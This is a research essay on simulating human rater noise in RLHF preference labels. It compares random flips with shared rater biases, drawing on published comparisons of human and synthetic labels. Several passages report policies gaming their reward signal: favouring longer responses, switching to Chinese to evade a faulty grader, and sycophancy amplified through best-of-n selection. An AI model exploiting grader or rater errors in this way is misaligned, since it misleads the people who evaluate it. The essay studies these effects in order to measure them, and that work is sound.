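One argument for treating label noise as a minor problem is that neural networks can tolerate a lot of it. A classifier can learn handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct digit is the most common label. Pairwise choices can tolerate less noise because there is only one wrong answer, so raters have to choose the correct label more than half the time. If they do, random mistakes cancel out as labels accumulate.

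The counterargument is that many human mistakes are predictable. A reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly also predicts their mistakes, and a policy that maximizes the reward model's score will move toward responses that raters misjudge. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about raters working under similar conditions. If those conditions push their choices in one direction on certain prompts, the reward model is likely to learn the shift as if it were a real preference.

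Random errors cancel over many comparisons but still matter for features that appear in only a few, so the type of error that dominates depends largely on how often a feature appears. With 25% of labels flipped, the share of labels favoring a feature has a standard error of √(0.19/m) after m comparisons. If raters also share a bias that shifts this share by 5 points, random error is typically larger than the bias below about 75 comparisons and smaller above that. Random error should therefore dominate for rare phrases and unusual failures, and shared bias for length, tone and formatting.

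Uniform-flip simulations mainly test the damage from rare features. AlpacaFarm also includes an error that raters share, since its simulated raters prefer longer responses, as its human raters do. Dubois and colleagues found that responses averaged 278 characters before optimization and 570 with best-of-16. The raters who judge the policies also prefer longer responses, so the policies' win rates can't be used to tell whether the extra length made the responses worse.

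A shared error does the most damage when the policy can exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two related cases from training with automatic graders. Both errors were systematic, but the policy learned to get around the grader in only one case. In the first, leaky programming tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrongly accepted answers did not grow over 800 training steps. In the second, a grader wrongly rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

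A bias in the labels doesn't always give the favored responses a higher average reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that a reward model can give responses that agree with the user a lower average score even when raters usually prefer them. Suppose disagreeing responses score 0, 90% of agreeing ones score 1 and the other 10% score −20. Agreeing responses win 66% of comparisons but average −1.1. Best-of-n would still choose an agreeing response nearly every time, because all the highest scores belong to that group. To predict what optimization will do, a simulation needs to reproduce the top of the score distribution as well as the average bias.

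Some noise described as systematic averages out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), "systematic shift noise" moves a rating of preference strength up or down one level with equal probability. The paper presents this as a model of raters who consistently misjudge strength, but a rater with a consistent bias would move most ratings in the same direction.

### Comparing simulated labels with human ones

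The earliest direct comparison suggests that human labels are somewhat less informative than perfect ones. When Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. If uniform flips alone explained that 40% gap, the flip rate would be about 11%. But human labels did better than synthetic ones on Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. Adding noise to the synthetic labels wouldn't reproduce that advantage.

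*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compares human and synthetic labels in more detail, using a simulated two-legged robot that learned to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of video clips, and the majority answer became the label. The synthetic rater always chose the clip that scored higher on the task's programmed reward function. Training used ten rounds of labels, then continued for another 310,000 steps without new ones. The table gives returns as a share of the return of a policy trained directly on the programmed reward.

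| Task | Labels that matched in the first round | Return after the first round, human / synthetic | Average return after the last round, human / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Human labels worked better at first, when the robot's movements were mostly random. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this was because people could call a pair a tie, which the synthetic rater never did. Synthetic labels worked better after the last round, when the robot was closer to the target behavior.

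Random rater error does not explain the later gap well, because taking the majority vote of 50 people removes most of it, except on pairs that split the crowd nearly evenly. The human labels also fell behind even as agreement rose during training, from a kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. People may have used different criteria from those in the programmed reward. One policy trained on human labels for walking ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. Because the programmed reward was also used to score the final policies, the comparison favored the synthetic labels wherever the two criteria differed.

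In language tasks, researchers have tested whether unreliable human labels behave like flipped labels by trying to repair them. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets, at least one of which has AI-generated labels. Five approaches to finding suspect pairs each had two versions, one that removed the pairs and one that reversed their labels. A separate reward model then scored policies trained on the cleaned data, and removal produced the higher average score in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

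Removing pairs with suspect labels worked better than reversing the labels, which suggests that most weren't simple flips, since reversal would have corrected those and kept the data. The largest difference came from a method that flagged a label when most reward models in a group disagreed with it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removal raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversal lowered it to 3.2. Yeh and Li examined 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which reversing a label can't fix.

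Imprecise detection could also explain much of this result. If only half the flagged labels are wrong, reversing them all corrects one half and corrupts the other. The result shows that reversing suspect labels usually works badly, but it can't show how many real errors are flips.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Random error alone could produce this rate, although Jha treats it as a difference between the groups. If all four raters had the same preferences and each flipped 18.5% of labels at random, about 9% of such comparisons would be reversed, leaving ties aside. That flip rate corresponds to 70% agreement between raters, which is well within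 the usual range.

Jha also compared disagreement with the difference in quality between the models that wrote the responses. The two groups' majority labels differed on 48% of comparisons between the models closest in quality and 51% of those between the models furthest apart. Under Bradley-Terry noise, disagreement should fall as the gap widens. The result is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry noise, though, because a better model can still write the worse response, and about half of all the comparisons needed a rule to break ties between the two experts.

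### What a closer simulation would need

A closer simulation would start from several human votes on each pair. In computer vision, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) criticizes earlier work for assuming uniform noise and builds its noise generator from errors in datasets where several people labeled the same images. For language models, collecting at least four votes per pair would show how much agreement varies between pairs, and allowing ties would show how often raters who are forced to choose have no preference. Gao, Alon and Metzler left ties out as unrealistic for text, but MT-Bench raters often chose them when allowed to.

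A simulation that treats raters as interchangeable can't reproduce lasting differences between them, even with several votes per pair. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, simulates five votes per comparison but draws them all from the same probability. Measuring lasting differences between real raters requires some of them to judge the same pairs twice. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice, equals half the variance between raters' average leanings on a pair. This assumes that repeated judgments are independent, so a rater who remembers their first answer would make the differences look larger than they are.

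Such a study could be affordable. If four raters judged each of 2,000 pairs and one of them judged it again, the study would need 10,000 judgments. Dubois and colleagues paid about $3,000 for that many labels. The difference between the two disagreement rates would have a margin of error of under 3 percentage points, small enough to estimate the average amount of lasting disagreement but not the amount for each pair. The dataset would also have to include raters' identities, which many public datasets omit.

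A gold model could supply the simulated raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a range of possible scores for a response instead of a single number. The predicted scores form separate clusters more often where human raters disagreed strongly. Sampling a new score for every vote would still miss lasting differences between raters, so each simulated rater would need preferences that carry over from one prompt to the next.

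The noise level should be matched to human data before anyone optimizes a policy. AlpacaFarm instead used 25%, the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. Using Bradley-Terry probabilities doesn't determine the noise level, because the share of labels that flip depends on the scale of the gold scores. With β = 1, the settings that Gao, Alon and Metzler report imply flip rates of about 21% for summaries and 29% for chat. Aouad and colleagues' gold model gave a flip rate of 33.6%, which implies that two raters would agree on only 55% to 66% of pairs.

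Researchers can also misjudge how much noise they have added. *ABC-Align* describes its random rater noise as realistic because it makes roughly 30% of pairs ambiguous. But under the paper's formula, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the reward differences have a standard deviation of about 6.3, so only about 2.5% of labels flip. Matching a human flip rate of 16% would require noise with a standard deviation about seven times as large. Comparing the simulated raters' agreement rate with one measured in human raters would have revealed the error.

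The final evaluation also needs noise. The simulation would keep the gold score as the measure of true quality, but simulated raters would judge the policies with a realistic number of votes. Repeating that evaluation many times would show how often a human study of the same size would detect a fall in true quality. The raters would need to make the same shared errors in training and evaluation, so that the simulated win rate could keep rising after the gold score has started to fall.

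In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Those shifts are about as large as the drop that a study near the peak would try to detect, so a simulation should also vary which raters judge the final policies.
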